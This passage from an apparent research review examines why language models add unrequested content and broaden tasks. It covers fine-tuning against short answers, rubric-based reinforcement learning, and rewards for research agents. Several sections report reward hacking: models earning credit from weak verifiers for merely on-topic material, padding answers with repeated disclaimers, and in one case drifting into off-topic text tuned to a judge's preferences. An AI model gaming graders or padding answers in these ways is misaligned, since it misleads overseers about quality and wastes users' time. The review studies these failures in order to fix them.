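The difference in continuation length is slight in the small model, and its interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 3.66 characters). In the 7B model the difference is large, at 41.50 characters (interval 36.62 to 46.39). The small model stopped immediately 48 times and the 7B model 3 times, but this doesn't show that larger models are worse at stopping, partly because Han counted stops differently. A stop in the small model counted only if it added no characters, while stops in the 7B model were identified using labels. The 7B model had also been instruction-trained before the experiment, and its three versions shared a system prompt.

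Models in other studies have also written past a good place to stop. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a fine-tuned model had to describe images in 30 to 40 words. Of its 253 descriptions that ran over, 233 had completed a sentence within that range. *TD-DPO* (2026) found that, in conversations about autism care, a model trained with direct preference optimization was less likely to stop after a complete response than one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training can therefore make a model less likely to stop, even when the training doesn't target length.

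A purely technical stopping fault looks different from what Han observed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model whose developers had accidentally excluded the end-of-document marker from what it learned to predict. On a set of reasoning problems, the model added extra text, often the start of an unrelated web page, after 63% of the answers that began correctly. Once the developers restored training on the marker, the score rose from 25 to 66.

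Han tested whether the end marker could also explain the long answers in the new experiment. Training on the marker shortened them, but training on the whole final part of the answer shortened them more. Uncertainty was not a good explanation either, because among 24 anti-short answers, the model was more confident in its word choices in the long ones than in the short ones. But the sample was small, and long texts may become easier to predict as they go on.

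#### How often each failure occurred

Han's study also labels 80 answers from the Qwen model by where they went wrong, with 40 for each of two instructions. The "mixed" label applies to answers with both faults.

| Instruction | Planning failures | Stopping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the current request | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Do not add unasked help | 1 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Both instructions together | 8 of 80 | 19 of 80 |

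Another eight answers were mixed, and the rest had neither fault or were unclear. Stopping failures were more common overall, but planning failures were slightly more common when the instruction was about scope. With only 40 answers per instruction, that slight difference could easily be due to chance.

The SmolLM2 labels cover 24 answers from each version. With mixed answers counted as both types of failure, planning failures rose from five in the baseline to eight in the anti-short version, and stopping failures rose from four to fifteen. Most of the increase was in stopping failures. This fits what Poddar, Koley and colleagues found in older models in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025). The minimal answer came at the start of about 81% of the replies they annotated, and most of the others opened with pleasantries.

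Planning failures would make more sense if models had some idea of an answer's length before they began. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of an answer from a model's internal state before it wrote a word. On ordinary-language questions, their estimates had 12% to 43% less error than always guessing the typical length. They don't call this a plan, because they haven't shown that the model uses the information. A model could also expect to write 200 words without having settled which question to answer.

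### Strengthening and reversing the effect

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so Han gave some versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model a second round of training, using either more example answers or pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the results when the models were told to cover only the current request, followed by how much each version added to a sufficient answer.

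| Training | Characters per answer | Characters added to a sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.16 | 2.54 |
| Baseline, then anti-short examples | 97.42 | 55.83 |
| Baseline, then preferences for fuller answers | 47.17 | 28.00 |
| Anti-short | 40.38 | 4.08 |
| Anti-short, then preferences for minimal answers | 13.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimal | 27.28 | 2.51 |
| Minimal, then preferences for baseline answers | 21.67 | 8.42 |

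Training examples that discouraged short answers had a far larger effect as a second stage than alone. With a neutral prompt, the twice-trained model's answers averaged 83 characters, so telling it to cover only the current request did not shorten them. Training on preferences for fuller answers had a weaker effect, and larger training runs didn't strengthen it.

The habit of avoiding short answers was also reversible, at least in this small model. After training on preferences for minimal answers, the model wrote less than the baseline did. It is unclear whether this was an improvement, because 13 characters may be too few for some of the answers, and Han measured their length but not their correctness. The sizes of these changes are also uncertain, because the second-stage figures come from 12 prompts per instruction and use different cases from the first-stage figures.

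The first-stage result also appeared in SmolLM2, but the amplification did not. When the prompt asked for only the current request to be covered, the baseline version's answers averaged 137.7 characters, the anti-short version's 225.7 and the minimal version's 154.0. Adding anti-short examples after the baseline training barely changed the average, which was 138.8. Adding preferences for minimal answers after the anti-short training partly reversed its effect, reducing the average to 165.3.

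Before any of this training, SmolLM2 also responded very differently to two instructions that a user might consider equivalent. It wrote 354 characters on average when told to give no extra help, but 122 when told to give only the answer. Han classifies the second as an instruction about explanations, though it also asks for a narrow answer. A user who fails to restrain a model with one wording may therefore succeed with another.

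### Six existing models

Han then gave six existing models narrowing instructions to leave out extra caveats, suggestions for next steps, or moralizing. The table shows how many answers fully followed the instructions.

| Model | No extra caveats | No next steps | No moralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 12 | 14 of 16 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 12 | 13 of 16 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen | 7 of 12 | 13 of 16 | 3 of 8 |
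| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 of 12 | 7 of 16 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 2 of 7 |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 4 of 12 | 4 of 16 | 0 of 8 |

Every model sometimes added material after the user had asked it not to, so the problem isn't limited to Han's trained versions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction most often, in 28 of 36 answers each. The test can't show that training against short answers caused the failures, because these models differ in many ways besides their training on answer length. An unwanted caveat may also stay within the scope of the user's question, so not every failure is necessarily task broadening.

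Han argues that the problem is specific to doing too much, since other trained habits were easier to suppress. The comparison with emojis is weak support for this, because the version trained to use emojis showed no habit for the instructions to suppress. It added none in the 36 answers with narrowing instructions and none in the 12 without them.

### From a longer answer to a different question

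The 240 training requests were variations on 12 source cases, with five kinds of framing and four ways of writing the body. This let Han compare the versions on closely matched requests, but a habit learned from 12 cases may not resemble one learned from the millions of varied examples used to train a commercial product. The intervals for the main result account for differences among the 50 test prompts but not for how much the result would change with other source cases.

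The anti-short example answers were also usually longer than the baseline answers, by a wider margin than separated the baseline answers from the minimal ones. The model may simply have learned to write longer answers. Other experiments had mixed results on how readily models learn length from examples. In *π²* (2026), models fine-tuned on long reasoning wrote longer outputs, but when Poddar and colleagues fine-tuned a wordy model on short human answers, its outputs became slightly longer.

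Han accepts that length may explain part of the result, but doesn't think it explains all of it, because the anti-short version differed from the baseline more than the minimal version did. However, unequal example lengths would produce the same pattern. The continuation test is better evidence, though a model that has learned to write long answers might also continue past a short one. A fairer comparison would lengthen the baseline examples to match the anti-short ones without adding content, for instance by restating the answer in more words.

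Even with that correction, length would not show what the extra text was about. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, uses a scope scale that distinguishes small additions and substantial expansion from replacing the task with a different one. Han's main measure would be the same for all three if the answers had the same number of characters. The planning and stopping labels are more informative, but they record when the model included too much, not whether its answer still addressed the user's question.

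The study therefore supports the claim that training against short answers makes a small model add more, even after the user asks for less. It does not show that the model also learns to answer a different question instead of the one asked. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a reward that favoured long answers led a model to pose extra questions and answer those too. To test for substitution, graders would need to check whether each answer contains what the user asked for, and then compare how often the three versions leave it out.

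## Reinforcement learning that rewards coverage

Han's small models learned to write more by imitating example answers. Reinforcement learning uses no example answers, so a preference for breadth would have to come from the reward.

When developers use a rubric as the reward, a model judge called a verifier marks every answer that the model produces in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the reward. Each item has a weight *w*, and the verifier's mark *g* is 1 if the item is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't:

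R = (sum of *w* × *g* over positive items + sum of |*w*| × (1 − *g*) over negative items) / (sum of |*w*| over all items)

Positive items describe merits, and negative items describe faults that an answer earns credit for avoiding. Every weight in their training data is positive, which leaves the coverage reward:

R = (sum of *w* × *g*) / (sum of *w*)

A positive item can still forbid something, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria." Suppose a model adds a passage that has probability *p* of satisfying another item of weight *w*, and probability *q* of breaking a prohibition of weight *v*. If the weights total *W*, the expected reward changes by (*pw* − *qv*)/*W*. If no item forbids the passage, *q* is zero, and adding the passage raises the expected reward whenever *p* is above zero. F1 is stricter, since adding a doubtful item raises the expected F1 only if the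 item's chance of being right exceeds half the current score.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the group were the three answers to the lease question, the short correct answer would score below average, so training would make it less likely.

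### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without search tools, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own automatically generated rubric. To see how much grading quality matters, they trained the model twice in each field, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one, and kept all other settings the same.

They chose the verifiers by comparing candidates' marks with those of a panel of three stronger judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each verifier, the table shows the percentage of all marks that agreed with the panel's majority and the percentage that gave credit when the majority did not.

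| Verifier | Agreed, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreed, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |

The panel took no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used it to check whether a rising reward reflected better answers or reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. At regular intervals, they took the items the model had just started to get credit for and counted those that all three judges rejected. With the weak verifier, the rejected share (by weight) rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters,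 behaved like the small one when trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support this contrast. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong verifier rose to about 0.32 and stayed there.

The rejection rates for the strong verifier are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

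#### Credit for being on topic

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 of these rejected credits and had language models sort them by cause. The most common cause, at 32.9%, was that an item had two requirements and the answer met only one. Two other causes are closer to broadening:

- **Topical alignment (21.1%):** the verifier checks only that the answer is on the right subject, not that it makes the required claim.
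- **Concept substitution (about 8.3%):** the verifier accepts a related but different concept.

One rubric item requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A verifier might wrongly give credit for a general account of how pregnancy affects the blood, or for an explanation of iron deficiency. A model could then earn the reward without stating the required fact, and general material about a subject will often be easier to produce than a specific fact.

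The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was similar for both and barely changed during training. The model therefore didn't move towards topical matches in particular. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers with rubric items, not with the user's question, so an answer wrongly credited for being on topic may still have addressed the right question.

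### Judging with and without the rubric

Better verification can't help if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions with the strong verifier. The panel judged the answers to 500 questions twice, with and without the rubric.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 questions with no tie, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the reverse happened on only eight. The same three models judged both times, so the difference comes from what they were asked to judge. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

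| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges rated the trained model 0.73 to 1.34 points lower for relevance, and its answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

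The overall rating fell in the other three runs too. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier, more than twice as much as with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. The strong verifier therefore reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

The judges working without the rubric were told to pay special attention to errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers, and the 78.4% might have been lower with more neutral instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with human experts only on individual rubric items, so the study doesn't show whether people would also have preferred the original model's answers.

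The effect was smaller when the same two models answered HealthBench questions. Relevance fell by 0.27 points, and the judges preferred the original on 57% of the questions, excluding ties, compared with 82% in the main test. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which contain more prohibitions. But the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't use them, so the kind of question is a more likely explanation.

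### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items by what a judge must check. Items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that require an error or other fault to be absent carried 8.6%. An answer that broke every prohibition could still have received a reward of 0.91. The table shows how the importance-weighted share of satisfied items changed over training.

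| Type of item | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

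The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. They carried 8.4% of the weight but accounted for about a fifth of total improvement. A model can learn one disclaimer and add it to almost any medical answer, whereas a specific fact helps with only a few questions.

Many of these items reward including facts that the user's question required, so 90.2% isn't the share of the reward that encourages broadening. Nobody has sorted the items by whether the question required them.

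Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics like these encourage a model to add relevant-seeming content, but they call their evidence correlational. When they compared answers to the same question at different points in training, answers that satisfied more of the presence items were also longer (a correlation of 0.53). Items about absence had no such relationship with length. But answers grew longer and satisfied more presence items as training went on, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A better test would train models that differ only in how much weight their rubrics give to absence. Mahmoud and colleagues propose such experiments but haven't run them.

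They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences between runs may be due to chance. Relevance dropped in all four runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop itself, though it may have affected its size.

#### A warning sign that misses the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a way to tell, with little compute, when training should stop. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak verifier it stopped shrinking around when those scores peaked.

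This would help a developer whose verifier makes mistakes, but not one whose rubric is incomplete. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so a developer who watched only the gap would have had no reason to stop, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model by then.

### Did the trained model answer a different question?

The relevance rating is the study's closest measure of broadening. A 7 means the answer is "entirely focused on the question", and a 4 means it is mostly on topic with some drift or padding. The trained model averaged 4.82, so its typical answer probably still addressed the question but had gained extra material.

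The rise in completeness is also evidence against widespread scope substitution, because an answer that left out what the user asked for should have looked less complete. But the average could have risen even if a minority of answers were substituted, and nobody checked individual answers for dropped conditions. The relevance scale combines drift with padding, so it's unclear how much of the 1.10-point fall came from broader answers and how much from wordier ones.

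The experiment is good evidence that a coverage reward can make answers longer, more complete and less focused. It is weaker evidence about research agents, which can draw on sources and often get questions that need long answers.

### How developers reward research agents

Four published systems show different ways of training an agent to write reports. They are examples and may not be typical of the field.

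#### DR Tulu

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with rubrics that change during training. Before training, a language model searches the web with the user's question and writes a first set of rubric items from the results. At each training step, a language model reads several of the agent's answers to the same question and writes new items that distinguish the good answers from the bad. Positive items describe strengths or newly found knowledge, and negative items describe faults.

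The score uses the same formula as *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, so a fault subtracts from the reward. DR Tulu can therefore penalize irrelevant content, but only when the rubric-writing model writes an item about it. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up sources before answering. Some answers included irrelevant Python code, which became less common after the rubric-writing model added items against it.

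An accurate section on a neighbouring topic is harder to recognize as a fault than stray code is. If one answer adds such a section and the rubric-writing model treats it as newly found knowledge, the section could even become a positive rubric item, and the agent's other answers to that question would lose reward for omitting it. The rubric-writing model is also instructed to use negative items sparingly and to target clear failures with them.

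After each step, the system discards any new item on which all the answers got the same mark, and keeps those with the most varied marks. This saves computing power, since an item that doesn't distinguish between answers can't affect GRPO. But if every answer included the same unrequested material, the system would also discard any item that penalized it.

DR Tulu also has smaller rewards for formatting, searching and citations. The search reward increases with the number of searches, up to three. The citation reward checks whether each source is relevant to the claim it's cited for and supports it. It doesn't check whether the claim is relevant to the user's question, so a well-sourced digression doesn't reduce this reward.

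The results give some reason to doubt that this training teaches agents to replace narrow questions with wider ones. Shao and colleagues used only questions that need long answers in the reinforcement learning, yet average accuracy on three sets of short-answer questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. An agent that had learned to answer a wider question should have become less accurate. But the judge checked only whether the answer was correct, so the agent may have added unrequested material. The comparison also used an early version of the agent, from 1,000 steps into training. DR Tulu also wrote about bleeding after tonsillectomy when the question mentioned the operation, so its training hadn't taught it to ignore such conditions.

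#### O-Researcher

The OPPO AI Agent Team (2026), in *O-Researcher*, uses a fixed formula in place of a rubric for each question:

R = 0.6 × quality + 0.2 × tool use + 0.2 × format

The quality score is a model judge's average rating on the four dimensions that *DeepResearch Bench* uses. The formula has no specific penalty for irrelevant content, although the judge could mark it down under instruction following or readability.

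The tool reward depends on *N*, the number of searches or the number of page visits, whichever is smaller. It is zero when *N* is below 2, (*N* − 2)/6 when *N* is between 2 and 8, and −1 above that. An agent that answers a question after one search and one page visit gets nothing for tool use, and one that makes eight of each gets the maximum. The penalty above 8 discourages endless searching, but up to that point the formula favours a wider search even when a question doesn't need one.

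Before the reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning had already excluded short answers. OPPO's team discarded any example with fewer than ten reasoning steps or five tool uses, and its prompt required every answer to have an introduction, body, conclusion and references. Reports then grew steadily longer during the reinforcement learning. *O-Researcher* interprets this growth as a sign of more detail, without checking whether the questions called for it. The agent's instruction-following score on *DeepResearch Bench* rose from 46.8 to 48.6 during this stage, so that benchmark gives no evidence that the agent had begun to neglect its instructions.

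#### Deep Research as Rubric

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent researches each question before a model writes the rubric. The reward is the share of rubric items that the answer satisfies, with all items weighted equally. About 27% of the items written by GPT-5 and 22% of those written by Gemini are prohibitions, but there is no separate penalty for irrelevance. The paper's example of a prohibition forbids a specific false claim about how a computation scales. An off-topic answer would probably never make that claim, so it would get credit for that item.

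In one published case, rewarding coverage corrected an agent's overly narrow search. The question was about the prevalence, clinical features and treatment outcomes of childhood tuberculosis in Nigeria. An agent trained on existing benchmark rubrics searched only for prevalence and scored 0.458. One trained on GPT-5's more detailed rubrics searched for all three topics without going beyond the question, and scored 0.667.

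Mei and colleagues also found that the reward can keep rising after answers stop addressing the question. They had a 30-billion-parameter model write the rubrics for its own next round of training, and deliberately continued training past their usual stopping point.

| Round | Average training reward | Average score on three research benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 |
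| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 |

By the fourth round, the model was writing coherent but off-topic text that matched the judge's preferences for format and keywords. This is a more extreme failure than broadening. The model wrote its own rubrics, which may have deteriorated along with its answers, so the result is weak evidence about training with sound rubrics.

#### LongCat-DeepResearch and commercial agents

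*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes how the team builds questions and rubrics for training but gives no formula for the reward. The rubrics can include negative conditions, and a review checks that each question, its evidence and its rubric form a coherent task. That review could remove items the question doesn't call for, but the report gives no figure for how often this happens.

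On *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, LongCat's agent scored higher than the research products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on both explicit and implicit requirements, but it scored only 66.3% for instruction following, compared with about 74% for OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. On *DeepResearch Bench*, the same agent had the highest score for instruction following, so the results don't consistently show that it covers more at the expense of the user's instructions. The tests also don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the system around the model.

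The table summarizes what the four systems disclose.

| System | Main reward | Penalty for irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Weighted rubric score, with items that change during training | Yes, if a generated negative item names it |
| O-Researcher | Average rating on four dimensions, plus tool use and format | No separate penalty |
| Deep Research as Rubric | Share of rubric items satisfied | No separate penalty |
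| LongCat-DeepResearch | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, though rubrics can include negative conditions |

Commercial developers disclose little about their rewards. According to the LongCat team, OpenAI's system card for deep research describes reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, including open-ended ones graded with rubrics. Such rubrics could reward coverage, but the effect on scope would depend on what they contain and how they treat extra material. Anthropic has published the criteria it uses to evaluate its research system, but these don't show what it rewards in training.

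## Rewards that also count unneeded content

Mahmoud and colleagues could show only that the coverage reward correlated with longer answers. Changing only the reward directly tests whether it causes the surplus content, which should then decrease if it does.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with FORK, a reward that lowers an answer's score for unneeded or false sentences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues used, on medical and science questions from the same collection. They trained one copy with the usual coverage reward and others with FORK or an alternative, and used the same grader in every run.

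### How FORK scores an answer

FORK treats the coverage reward as a measure of recall and adds a measure of precision. Suppose the rubric for the lease question has two equally weighted items, the 60-day notice period and clause 14. A model answers, "The tenant must give 60 days' notice. Clause 14 sets this period. So the tenant has to tell the landlord 60 days ahead. Landlords must give notice too."

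1. **Splitting the answer.** A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and transitions. This answer has four units.
2. **Sharing the credit.** For each rubric item that the answer satisfies, a grader identifies the units that helped to satisfy it. Those units share one point of credit equally, whatever the item's weight. The first and third sentences both state the 60 days, so they get 0.5 each. The second gets 1 for the clause, and the last gets nothing.
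3. **Setting a threshold.** The grader reads the question, the answer and the credits, but not the rubric, and decides how much credit a unit needs to count as necessary. A question that calls for a list can have a low threshold, since many units may share the credit for one item. A unit with no credit never counts as necessary. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first three sentences. Equal shares can't distinguish a statement from its repetition, so the published instructions also tell the grader to remove later duplicates, which eliminates the third.
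4. **Checking the facts.** The grader separately judges whether each unit is correct. A true fact applied to the wrong situation counts as an error, but an accurate digression counts as correct.
5. **Combining the scores.** Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, here 2 out of 4. Recall is the coverage reward, here 1. FORK combines them with a weighted version of F1:

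F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is ordinary F1, and a higher β gives recall more weight. At β = 1.25, the example answer scores 0.72, but a coverage reward would give it the maximum score.

The formula can also reverse the ranking that a coverage reward would give. Under a coverage reward, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 would beat one with a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.6. Under the formula with β at 1.25, the padded answer scores 0.37 and the more focused one scores 0.66.

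### What changed when the reward changed

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with several other ways to discourage surplus content:

- **OnlineRubrics** adds items to the rubric during training, based on comparisons between the model's current answers and the original model's.
- **Two general items** adds the same two requirements to every rubric, that everything in the answer be necessary and that everything be correct.
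- **Heavier negative items** has a language model raise the weight of items that forbid something.
- **Overall preference** drops the rubric score and rewards an answer that the grader prefers to the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together.
- **Generic criteria** keeps FORK's formula but asks the grader directly whether a concise answer to the question would include each unit.

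The table shows results on the medical test questions, with one column for HealthBench. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. Length is in characters, and the other figures are percentages. FORK and the generic criteria both used β = 1.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
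| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 | 7.1 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 | 22.1 |
| Two general items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 | 18.5 |
| Heavier negative items | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 | 6.3 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 | 71.6 |
| Generic criteria | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 4,312 | 63.4 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 | 74.1 |

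In their summary, Ryu and colleagues report that the win rate improved from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The lower figure in each pair is the win rate for OnlineRubrics. The plain coverage reward did even worse, at 3.1% and 7.1%.

FORK's answers were less than half as long as those from the coverage reward, with slightly lower recall. Raising β to 1.25 brought recall to 35.8%, level with the coverage reward, at a precision of 49.0%, and the answers were still less than half as long. The model, questions and grader were the same, so this is strong evidence that the coverage reward caused the surplus. FORK adds the necessity check and the factual check together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

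The judge's relevance ratings measure broadening more directly than length does. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original model averaged 5.95, the coverage-trained model 4.05 and the FORK-trained model 5.87. FORK undid nearly all the loss in relevance, and the model trained with it was also rated more complete than the coverage-trained model (5.73 against 5.34).

Part of the surplus was repetition, however. Asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it, the coverage-trained model answered, signed off, and then started again, eventually recommending the same three antihistamines four times. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a similar behavior, verbosity exploitation, in which a model writes long answers of little substance to satisfy a demand for completeness. FORK removed the repetition, but its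 answer still included unrequested advice on dehumidifiers and allergy testing.

#### Why the simpler changes did less

Adding two general items hardly reduced the length, probably because two items count for little in a long rubric. A model can fail both and still score higher by satisfying several others. Negative items with more weight did no better. They penalize only the faults they list, whereas every unneeded sentence lowers FORK's precision, even if the rubric's writer didn't anticipate it.

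The comparison between FORK and the generic criteria is less certain because it depends on the judge's instructions. The main instructions, from Mahmoud and colleagues, favour short, accurate answers over long ones with errors. With a different set of instructions, the win rates on the medical questions were 84.8% for FORK and 84.6% for the generic criteria. The same change raised the win rate from 20.7% to 88.6% for another version of FORK, in which a model wrote a list of faults to avoid for each question before training. The evidence is therefore stronger for measuring precision at all than for FORK's particular way of measuring it.

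The effects on the science questions were in the same direction but smaller. With β at 1.25, FORK's win rate was 61.5%, compared with 38.6% for the coverage reward, and its answers were about a third shorter. On ResearchQA, which the model hadn't trained on, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but recall of the content the rubrics required fell noticeably, from 64.4% to 58.9%.

### When the rubric itself is too broad

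FORK can't correct a rubric that requires more than the user asked for, because it credits each unit according to the rubric. In the original lease example, the rubric had five equally weighted items, one for the number of days and four for general points about notice. Suppose each statement in an answer matches one item and counts as necessary and correct. The table shows the scores with β at 1.25, under this rubric and under one that has only the item for the number of days.

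| Answer | Coverage, five items | FORK, five items | Coverage, one item | FORK, one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the number and the clause | 0.2 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| B: four general statements, no number | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| C: the number and the four statements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |

With a narrow rubric, FORK fixes a fault in the coverage reward, which doesn't distinguish A from C. With the broad rubric, FORK still scores B well above A, so it would still reward scope substitution. Giving the number more weight would lower B's recall but not its precision, because necessity credit doesn't depend on the weights.

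The grader considers what the question needs only at the threshold, but the threshold can't solve the problem either. In answer C, the number and the four general statements all have a credit of 1, so any threshold that keeps the number also keeps the statements.

Ryu and colleagues tested their necessity judgements by deleting units from 40 answers, starting with the 51% of units that FORK classified as unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until they had deleted 40% of all units. The deleted units therefore did little to satisfy the rubric, but the test can't show which units, deleted or remaining, the user needed.

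#### How broad are model-written rubrics?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared rubrics written by language models with rubrics written by people. The human annotators saw only the user's instruction, not any answers, and listed 2 to 10 essential conditions. A senior reviewer then removed anything non-essential. Across five automatic methods, 54% to 76% of the model-written items matched nothing in the human rubric, and the model-written rubrics missed at least 46% of the human items.

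An item without a match may be too broad, but it may also demand a particular method or make a reasonable point that the annotators left out. A separate rating of how essential each item was to the instruction is more informative. The lowest rating went to 17.9% of model-written items and 10.1% of human-written ones, so both models and people wrote unnecessary items, but models did so more often.

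The difference affected the judges' decisions. Seven models had to choose the better of two answers, first with rubrics they had written themselves and then with the human rubrics. Their accuracy was 47–60% with their own rubrics and 73–85% with the human ones. The gap may be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

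In two of their examples, a rubric penalizes an answer for being open about its scope. In the first, a user asks for code that converts every SQL query into the format of MongoDB, another database. The human rubric requires the answer to admit that "all cases" is unrealistic and to say which cases it covers. The model-written rubric requires particular programming tools, accepts an answer that falsely claims to cover everything, and fails the one that states its limits. In the second, a user asks what 120,000 will save over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The model-written rubric rewards an answer that assumes 3% and rejects one that asks for the rate.

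FORK would have the same problem. If an agent writes "I could not find the notice clause, so this is the general rule", the sentence would probably earn no credit, and so count as unneeded, unless the rubric includes an item for it. Training would then discourage agents from disclosing that they broadened the task.

### Checking content against the question

A reward can also depend directly on whether the content fits the user's request. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) adopted this kind of reward in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* after a problem in an early version of their training. They were rewarding a model for satisfying a checklist written for each instruction, and it sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself, which is close to scope substitution.

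They therefore added one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly "without excessive or off-topic information" and to match the tone of the instruction. They had a larger model score pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each item, then used direct preference optimization to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

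The trained model improved on all five tests of instruction following and general helpfulness. The most relevant result is on content constraints, which limit what counts as a valid answer to an open question. In one of the tests, FollowBench, the share of content-constraint cases in which the model met every constraint rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. Training with two standard reward models, which give each answer a single overall score, lowered it to 52.8% and 58.4%. A checklist can therefore teach a model to respect narrowing conditions, provided that its items come from the instruction. The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of the checklist item against off-topic content.

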